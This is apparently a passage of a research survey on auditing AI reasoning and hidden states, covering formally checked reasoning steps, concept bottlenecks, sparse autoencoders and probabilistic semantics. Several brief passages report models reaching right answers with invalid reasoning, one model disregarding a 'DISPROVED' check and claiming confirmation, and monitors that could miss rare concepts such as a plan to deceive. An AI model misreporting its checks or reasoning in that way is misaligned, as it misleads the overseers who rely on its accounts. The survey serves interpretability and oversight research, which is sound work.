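Training can encourage a model to write in a checkable form without forcing it to. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, and training makes the ones that earn high rewards more likely. In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026) first rewarded a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, mainly for right answers to logic puzzles. Its accuracy on hard puzzles rose from 46.0% to 91.3%, but only 22.0% of its outputs had both a right answer and valid reasoning, as judged by another language model.

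Their alternative, PRoSFI, has the model reason in prose and then list its steps in a fixed format. Each step names fewer than five premises or earlier steps, a rule and one conclusion. If `h1` is the clinic's billing rule and `h2` says that Ana treated Ben, a step might be:

`id: s1, dependencies: [h1, h2], conclusion: billed(ana, ben), rule: modus ponens`

A prover checks the steps after the model has finished writing. The output earns 1.0 if the answer is right and every step passes, 0.3 if the answer is right but a step fails, 0.1 if only the format is right, and nothing otherwise. A step that derived `billed(ben, ana)` from the same premises would fail, so an output with the right answer would earn 0.3 instead of 1.0.

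Chen and colleagues also asked for complete Lean proofs. The "extra" puzzles in the table are new and harder, and "sound" means a right answer with valid reasoning.

| Training | Hard: right | Hard: sound | Extra: right | Extra: sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the answer | 91.3% | 22.0% | 87.0% | 11.9% |
| Complete Lean proofs | 92.3% | 33.1% | 83.2% | 10.5% |
| PRoSFI | 93.0% | 76.1% | 91.9% | 56.1% |

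PRoSFI made far more of the reasoning sound without reducing accuracy. The Lean proofs helped much less. Few compiled, and those that did often consisted of a single general command that had little to do with the model's prose.

These puzzles suit the method well. Chen and colleagues left out those whose answer is "uncertain", and the prompt supplies a correct formula for every premise. With a clinic's letters, the model would have to translate the premises into formulas itself, and the prover would accept a mistranslated one.

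Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning*, trained models to run checks while they reason. The model writes a step in prose, expresses it as code, reads the result and continues, for up to four rounds. LogicTrack also checks steps as they appear, but from outside the model and without training it.

According to the abstract, the method penalises faulty intermediate steps. The reward, however, has terms for the final answer, format, length and number of checks, but none for the solver's verdict. The verdict can influence the model only because the model receives it as input before generating the next step.

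| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Average on six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Before this training | 30.0% |
| Trained on the same data without formal checks | 37.0% |
| SimpleTIR, which uses code mainly to calculate | 49.4% |
| Trained with formal checks | 51.9% |

Cao and colleagues report a relative improvement of 10.4% over earlier methods, or 4.9 percentage points over a model that scored 47.0%. Their model led SimpleTIR by only 2.5 points, and SimpleTIR did much better on the mathematics competition AIME 2024, at 41.0% against 20.8%. The larger gap between 37.0% and 51.9% does not isolate the value of checking either, because the model with formal checks could also use code to calculate.

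At first, the training examples required a verdict after every block of reasoning, which led models to write indirect proofs of simple sums instead of calculating them. Dropping this requirement improved their mathematics. Reinforcement learning still took about twice as long as it did for a comparable model without tools.

### Could the model compute its answer elsewhere?

A model might satisfy an imposed form while reaching its answer by another route. Steerling-8B has such a route in its remainder, which is defined as whatever the concepts miss. The three parts therefore always add up to the original hidden state, and the "bottleneck" removes no information when the model is in use. Only training pushes the model to rely on the concepts. Madsen and colleagues calculate that concepts account for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions to its output scores. That figure includes unlabelled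 concepts, so the share an auditor can read in words is smaller. They tried removing the remainder but kept it because the model lost too much capability without it.

Labelled concepts can hide information too. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out that a component can predict a concept while also encoding other information. A component labelled "sports", for example, might also carry information about gender. The breakdown of the scores would still be exact, but the label would not fully describe what produced them. Almudévar and colleagues propose a training penalty on this extra information.

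Madsen and colleagues tested whether adding a concept's direction to the hidden states makes the model write about that concept. This often worked after the main training, but roughly a third of the concepts never became active in the bottleneck, however strongly the researchers added them. Further training that included such edits raised the average score for the concept's presence in the text from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2.

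DisCoCat is less exposed to the objection, because it computes a sentence's meaning only from the words' tensors and the way they combine. But a verb's million learned numbers can still contain associations that nobody has noticed. In Palangi and colleagues' network, the layer with symbols and roles feeds into ordinary layers, which can use its vectors in any way. The "Time Lord" answer suggests that these later layers used the symbol for "Who", but to confirm this, someone would have to change the symbol and see whether the answer changed.

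The evidence is more worrying for written reasoning. The model that Chen and colleagues rewarded for its answers was usually right without a valid argument, so it evidently did not need one. PRoSFI greatly improved its arguments but only slightly improved its answers. Training may have changed how the model solves the puzzles, or mainly how it writes up the solutions. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the checked steps may not cover all of the prose. They found invalid deductions in five of the ten trained-model outputs they read, but do not say whether the prover had passed those five.

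Cao and colleagues describe a case, from the early version that required constant verdicts, in which a model disregarded its own check. The problem asked for the smallest perfect cube that is the sum of three consecutive integers, which is 27 (8 + 9 + 10). The model proposed 81, which is not a cube, and the check returned "DISPROVED". The model then wrote that a closer look had confirmed 81. One case cannot show how often this happens, but researchers could measure it by giving models false verdicts and counting how many of their answers change.

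## Where do discrete categories fail to fit learned representations?

An auditor could most easily apply types and predicates to a model's hidden states if each state were made up of separate concepts from a fixed list, each either present or absent. The linear representation hypothesis, a common mathematical version of this assumption, holds that a hidden state is a weighted sum of directions, one for each concept, with most weights equal to zero. But a weight can have any size, so someone still has to decide how large a weight counts as "present". The hypothesis may also be wrong, since some concepts seem to need more than one direction, and different methods produce different lists of concepts.

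Even when a list of concepts is correct, the concepts can be hard to read from a model's hidden states. Models probably represent more concepts than their hidden states have dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. This is called superposition. Suppose one number stores two rarely mentioned people, with positive values for Ana and negative values for Ben. Setting negative values to zero recovers how strongly Ana is present, provided that Ben is absent. In "Ana treated Ben", the two may cancel out. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) compares ways of reading two concepts from one dimension. Any linear readout misses at least half of each concept's variation, while a readout that sets negative values to zero becomes almost perfect as the concepts become rarer. A linear probe can therefore fail to find a concept that the rest of the network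 can still use.

### Concepts that lie on curves

In 2024, Joshua Engels and colleagues reported that language models represent the days of the week in a circle, with Sunday as close to Monday as Monday is to Tuesday. A line numbered from 1 to 7 puts Sunday and Monday at opposite ends, and a list of seven unrelated concepts doesn't show which days are neighbours.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found more shapes of this kind in Llama-3.1-8B. ("Manifold" is the mathematical term for curves, surfaces and their higher-dimensional equivalents.) They filled sentence templates with different ages, temperatures, days and colours, then plotted the hidden states from layer 19 in a few dimensions. The points formed smooth curves and surfaces, with colours arranged by hue and lightness. When they moved a hidden state gradually from the average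 for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the model's word probabilities also changed gradually.

We can calculate the error introduced by dividing a circle into categories. Suppose the circle has radius 1, and we approximate each point using one of k evenly spaced directions, with whatever weight fits best. Every point is within half a gap, or an angle of π/k, of the nearest direction. The part of the point that this direction cannot reproduce has length equal to the sine of the angle between them, so the worst error is sin(π/k).

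| Number of categories | Worst error |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.71 |
| 7 | 0.43 |
| 12 | 0.26 |
| 24 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 0.06 |

An auditor who can accept an error of 0.1 needs 32 categories, and one who can accept only 0.01 needs 315. The number depends on the chosen tolerance because the circle has no natural division into categories. Seven categories would be exact if every hidden state lay on one of the seven days, but not if some lay in between, as they might for "late on Tuesday night". Two coordinates describe every point exactly, but neither corresponds to "Tuesday" or any other predicate an auditor could use.

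Dividing a continuous representation into discrete categories can be harmless when the auditor's own rule sets the boundary. If a clinic requires Ana to treat any patient whose temperature is above 38 °C, then `fever(ben)` has a clear threshold, even if the model represents temperature as a smooth curve. Problems arise when the auditor has no such rule and relies on categories that an autoencoder happened to learn.

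### What a sparse autoencoder does with a curve

Bhalla and colleagues describe three ways in which a sparse autoencoder might represent a curve:

- *Capture:* a small, fixed group of features reproduces every point, much as two coordinates do for a circle.
- *Shattering:* each feature covers its own stretch of the curve, and features for different stretches rarely fire together.
- *Dilution:* many overlapping features fire at each point, and no small group accounts for the whole curve.

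They first tested autoencoders on artificial data containing 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices. The autoencoders captured the shapes best when about four features could fire at once. With fewer, the autoencoders broke the shapes up, and with many more they used redundant features.

Bhalla and colleagues then trained five kinds of autoencoder on Llama's hidden states, using 500 million tokens of text, and kept those that reproduced more than 85% of the variation. On average, these showed dilution, needing many more features to describe a curve than the curve had dimensions. To represent calendar years, most autoencoders learned some features for the last digit, each active for every tenth year, and others for the decade. The year 1987 might therefore appear as "ends in 7" and "1980s". Both labels would be correct, but an auditor could not tell from the first that 1987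 is close to 1988. Editing one such feature may also push a hidden state off the curve, which Bhalla and colleagues suggest is one reason such edits often work badly.

A statistical analysis of which features tend to fire together, and which tend not to, can reassemble some of the shapes. It recovered groups of features for temperature, colour and political bias, as well as an unexpected group for the uncertainty of scientific measurements. Comparing the features' directions did not recover these groups. Bhalla and colleagues still call such analysis a workaround, because many features respond to several things at once.

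Curves could also use up features that an autoencoder needs for rarer concepts. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) modeled this mathematically, assuming that each new feature goes wherever it most reduces the total error. A yes-or-no concept needs only one feature, but a curve can take thousands, each of which reduces the error slightly. If the curve represents a very common concept, these small gains can outweigh the benefit of adding a feature for a rare concept. In one simulation with a single common curve and many yes-or-no concepts, an autoencoder with 100 million features found only 3 million concepts. The missing concepts would be the rarest, and might include one that an auditor is looking for, such as a plan to deceive a user.

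In the model, the frequency of the i-th most common concept is proportional to 1/i^(1+α), and the error left after giving a curve n features is proportional to 1/n^β. The problem arises when β is smaller than α. In that case, if every concept is a curve of this kind, the number of concepts found grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), where N is the number of features. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, an autoencoder with 100 times as many features would find about 25 times as many concepts.

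Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real autoencoders behave this way, and some of their evidence suggests otherwise. When the artificial points varied in their distance from the centre of the shape, as real hidden states seem to, extra features stopped helping after about two per dimension. They also tried to estimate α from how often features fire in Google's Gemma Scope autoencoders. Firing rates fell with rank as power laws with exponents of 0.57 and 0.74, from which they estimated α at about 0.5 to 0.7. But the exponent in their own formula is 1 + α, so α would be negative and curves would not crowd out rarer concepts. Either estimate is rough, because how often a feature fires may not match how often a concept occurs. Bhalla and colleagues later showed that autoencoders do divide curves among many features in Llama, but they did not show that rarer concepts go missing as a result.

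### Why two autoencoders give two lists

An auditor who trains two sparse autoencoders on the same model can get two different lists of features. One reason is feature splitting. Suppose a small autoencoder has room for only one feature for medical staff. It will learn a general one that fires for both doctors and nurses. With room for two, it may learn one for doctors and one for nurses, each including what the two have in common, and no general feature. Training penalises or limits the number of active features, and this split lets the autoencoder represent a doctor with one active feature instead of a general one plus a specific one.

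In a related failure, feature absorption, a general feature remains but stops firing on some inputs where a more specific one fires instead. For example, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, searched an embedding model for a feature that fires on words beginning with "a". The table shows how often the best one fired on four groups of these words.

| Features in the autoencoder | "ah…" | "ab…" | "ap…" | "as…" |
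|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The autoencoder with 2,048 features had separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as", and its general feature missed most of those words. If a feature for medical staff missed doctors in the same way, a monitor that relied on it could fail to detect that Ana, a doctor, treated Ben.

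The list of features an autoencoder learns also depends on chance. Peng and colleagues trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets details such as the starting weights. The share of features with a match in the other autoencoder was 92% with 512 features, 87% with 4,096 and 54% with 32,768. The test was lenient, since two features counted as a match if the angle between their directions was at most about 46 degrees. Some of the disagreement may arise because hidden states lie along curves. If they are spread evenly around a circle, seven evenly spaced directions fit equally well however they are rotated, so training could produce any of these sets.

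Standard evaluations may not show which list is better. Shi and colleagues cite a test of autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points. These autoencoders scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several evaluations.

### The case for a fixed list

Peng and colleagues argue that the lists can vary even if models have a fixed set of basic concepts, which they call atomic features. Their theory assumes a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which there are M atomic features, no text uses more than K of them, and their directions differ enough for a suitable method to recover them.

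From this they prove that if texts combine the features in enough different ways, no other exact list can describe every text with fewer than K features at a time, and any shorter list must sometimes use at least 2K. Suppose someone tries to shorten the list by replacing "tree" and "sidewalk" with a single feature for a tree beside a sidewalk. Describing a tree on its own now takes that feature and another that means "without the sidewalk". Peng and colleagues' Lean proofs show that the theorems follow from the assumptions, but not that language models satisfy those assumptions.

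No autoencoder is large enough to hold every atomic feature. By a second theorem, larger autoencoders recover more of them under further conditions, starting with the most common. Peng and colleagues tested three predictions that follow from this on two large embedding models, Nemotron and one from Google's Gemini family. They used about 90 million texts and autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features.

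| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Many features in a small autoencoder reappear in every larger one. | Of the features in autoencoders of size 4,096, 73% (Gemini) and 69% (Nemotron) had a match in all five larger sizes. |
| Autoencoders trained on different texts share features. | Between 26% and 59% of features matched. For principal components, the directions in which the data vary most, the median was 1% and the maximum 15%. |
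| Large autoencoders recover both general and specific concepts. | For spelling, geography and species, the average score at every level was best with 65,536 or 131,072 features. |

The third prediction is the most surprising. The feature for "a" returned in the largest autoencoder, although researchers had generally expected larger autoencoders to split concepts more finely. The largest autoencoder also separated mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers franchise, which a single feature had mixed in an autoencoder of size 4,096. In a type-theoretical lexicon such as Retoré's, a person separates such senses in advance. When Peng and colleagues let smaller autoencoders use more features at once, the temporary loss of "a" disappeared, so some splitting may come from a poor choice of settings rather than from the model.

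These results are good evidence that autoencoders find something stable, but they don't provide the fixed list of features that an auditor wants. In autoencoders of size 32,768, only 49% of features for Gemini and 39% for Nemotron had a match in both larger sizes. Common features were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts, but auditors often look for rare ones. Peng and colleagues also say that the theory still needs to be tested on residual streams.

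The theory offers another explanation for the circle of days. Suppose each day has its own direction, unrelated to the others, and the feature for Tuesday also fires weakly for Monday and Wednesday. As a text moves through the week, one feature fades while the next grows, and the hidden states trace a loop. Peng and colleagues found that small groups of features can reproduce the curved arrangements of dates and colours. The gradual change between Wednesday and Thursday in Llama is consistent with both accounts, because one feature slowly replacing another could also produce it. On either account, an auditor who reads only the strongest feature loses information about what lies between two days.

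### Are grammatical categories sharp?

In categorial grammar, a phrase either has the type NP or does not. *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* (2025) argues that grammar is mostly discrete and word meaning more continuous. Reference to individuals is largely discrete too, since two people with the same name are still two people. If that is right, sharp categories should be easier to find for who treated whom than for what counts as treating.

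Even parts of speech have blurred edges. In *Semantic Space of Parts of Speech*, Milička, Kraus and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to predict parts of speech from word vectors in five European languages. The networks passed the information through only three numbers so that it could be plotted. In French, nouns, verbs and adjectives formed distinct arms with words scattered between them. One of these words was "oublié", which can be an adjective ("forgotten") or part of a past tense ("j'ai oublié"). But the study used word2vec, an older method that gives each spelling a single vector for all its uses. A word with two clear-cut uses would also land in the middle, so the position of "oublié" does not show that either use is borderline.

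Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, avoided this problem by using hidden states, which differ from one use of a word to the next. They studied 78 words that occur as both nouns and verbs, such as "walk", and 49 nouns that occur as both subjects and objects. For each word in each class, they averaged the hidden states and split the result into four parts:

`overall average + word + class + interaction`

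The interaction is what remains after accounting for the word and the class separately. If a model marked every subject by adding the same vector, there would be no interaction.

The six models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The table shows how much of the variation in the word-by-class averages each part explained in the final layer.

| | Word | Class | Interaction |
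|---|---|---|---|
| Noun or verb | 66–85% | 4–8% | 10–24% |
| Subject or object | 83–90% | 5–10% | 5–9% |

Houghton and colleagues then removed the direction that all subjects share and trained a probe on what was left. In the largest model of each family, the probe still distinguished a word's uses as a subject from its uses as an object with 80% and 84% accuracy, where chance is 50%. A probe for a single universal "subject" direction therefore misses some of what the model represents about the role.

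They call the interaction idiosyncratic, meaning that it is specific to a particular word in a particular class. But a regular system can also produce an interaction. For example, a model could represent Ana as 2, Ben as 1, subjects as 5 and objects as 3, and multiply each name's number by its role's number, as a tensor product does.

| | Subject (5) | Object (3) |
|---|---|---|
| Ana (2) | 10 | 6 |
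| Ben (1) | 5 | 3 |

The overall average is 6. Ana's average is 2 above that, and the average for subjects is 1.5 above it. Adding these gives 9.5 for Ana as the subject of "Ana treated Ben", but the true value is 10, so the interaction is 0.5. The experiment is therefore evidence against the simplest additive scheme but not against sharp roles. Some of the interaction may still be irregular, since McCoy and colleagues found that real hidden states follow a role-filler formula only approximately. The network's design can also create an interaction. In small networks with a standard nonlinear step, Houghton and colleagues detected an interaction in 45% of runs on artificial languages that had none, compared with the 5% expected by chance.

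In *Neural Language Models Learn the Contextual Distributions of Dependency Structures*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how a network might form categories. They trained small masked models, which fill in missing words, on an artificial language with two patterns, BAA and ABA, where each letter stands for any of 20 words. The patterns have the same parts in different orders, like "Ana treated Ben" and "Ben treated Ana". Words from group M accompany only BAA, and words from group N accompany only ABA. M words occur with A and B words as often as N words do, so counting which individual words occur together cannot distinguish the groups. A model has to learn which whole pattern each group accompanies.

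In the main model, the vectors for A and B words had separated by training step 4,000, and those for M and N words by step 39,200. In a control language where M and N words both accompanied ABA, their vectors had still not separated after 1.5 million steps. Wang and colleagues tested 100 models on combinations missing from the training data, and by the end of training the models gave almost all the probability to words from the right group.

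A model can therefore learn a category from the contexts in which words occur and still apply it almost as a sharp class. But the words in this experiment belonged to sharp classes from the start, so it doesn't show what a model does with natural language, where a word may share only some of its contexts with the rest of its class.

### Replacing yes or no with probabilities

Bradley, Terilla and Vlassopoulos (2021), in *An Enriched Category Theory of Language*, propose a mathematical description of language that has no grammatical types at all. It uses category theory, where a category is a collection of objects with arrows between them that can be chained together. Here the objects are expressions, from single words to long texts. An ordinary category could have an arrow from "red" to "red firetruck" because the second expression contains the first. Bradley and colleagues replace the arrow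 with a number:

`L(x, y) = π(y | x)`

This is the probability that expression x extends to expression y, and it is 0 if y does not contain x. The result is a category enriched over the numbers from 0 to 1, which means that it satisfies two conditions:

`L(x, x) = 1`
`L(x, y) × L(y, z) ≤ L(x, z)`

As an illustration, they give "red" a probability of 0.02 of extending to "red firetruck", 0.00001 of extending to "red idea" and 0 of extending to "blue sky". The clinic's sentences could have these made-up values:

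| From | To | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ana treated | Ana treated Ben | 0.3 |
| Ana treated Ben | Ana treated Ben on Monday | 0.1 |
| Ana treated | Ana treated Ben on Monday | 0.03 |
| Ana treated | Ben treated Ana | 0 |

The third number is the product of the first two. The last is 0 because "Ben treated Ana" does not contain "Ana treated". The numbers therefore distinguish the two sentences without a parser or a list of roles. This method suits language models, which learn how likely each continuation is from text without grammatical labels.

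Bradley and colleagues define the meaning of an expression as the full set of probabilities with which it extends to other texts. They then define versions of "and", "or" and "implies" for these meanings. In the yes-or-no version, "red" implies "blue" in a given context if every text that contains both the context and "red" also contains "blue". This might hold when the context is "French flag" but fails when it is "ruby".

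An auditor could not use this in place of entailment, because "Carla denies that Ana treated Ben" contains "Ana treated Ben" without asserting it. The version with degrees has a further problem. For context c, the degree to which x implies y is the lowest value, over all texts d, of

`π(d | y) / min(π(d | c), π(d | x))`

with a maximum of 1. If any possible text contains c and x but not y, the top of the fraction is 0 and so is the degree. Language models usually give every text at least a tiny probability. Taken literally, the formula would therefore give 0 to almost every implication whose conclusion was not already part of the context or the premise.

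Extension probabilities can also be low when an inference is certain. "Ana treated Ben on Monday" entails "Ana treated Ben", but Bradley and colleagues' category of meanings links the two sentences by the probability of extending the shorter to the longer, which is only 0.1 in the table. Likewise, "Ana treated Ben" entails "Ana treated Ben or Ben treated Ana", but hardly anyone would continue the sentence that way. Conversely, "and billed him" may be a likely continuation of "Ana treated Ben" even though that sentence doesn't entail that Ana billed Ben.

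Even with a better measure, one that gave every valid inference a degree of 1 and weaker inferences less, an auditor would lose much of what makes a proof useful. A chain of valid steps is valid at any length, but if degrees multiply, as in the second condition above, 20 steps of 0.95 guarantee only 0.36 for the whole argument. Accepting every step above a threshold does not solve this, since two steps of 0.9 guarantee only 0.81. The auditor would also have to choose the threshold, much as they had to choose an acceptable error for the circle. And when an inference fails with a degree of 0.8, the reviewer has nothing like a solver's counterexample to examine.

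An auditor could use probabilities to decide which steps to send to a solver first. But if those probabilities came from how people usually continue a text, a common mistake could look safer than an unusual valid step.
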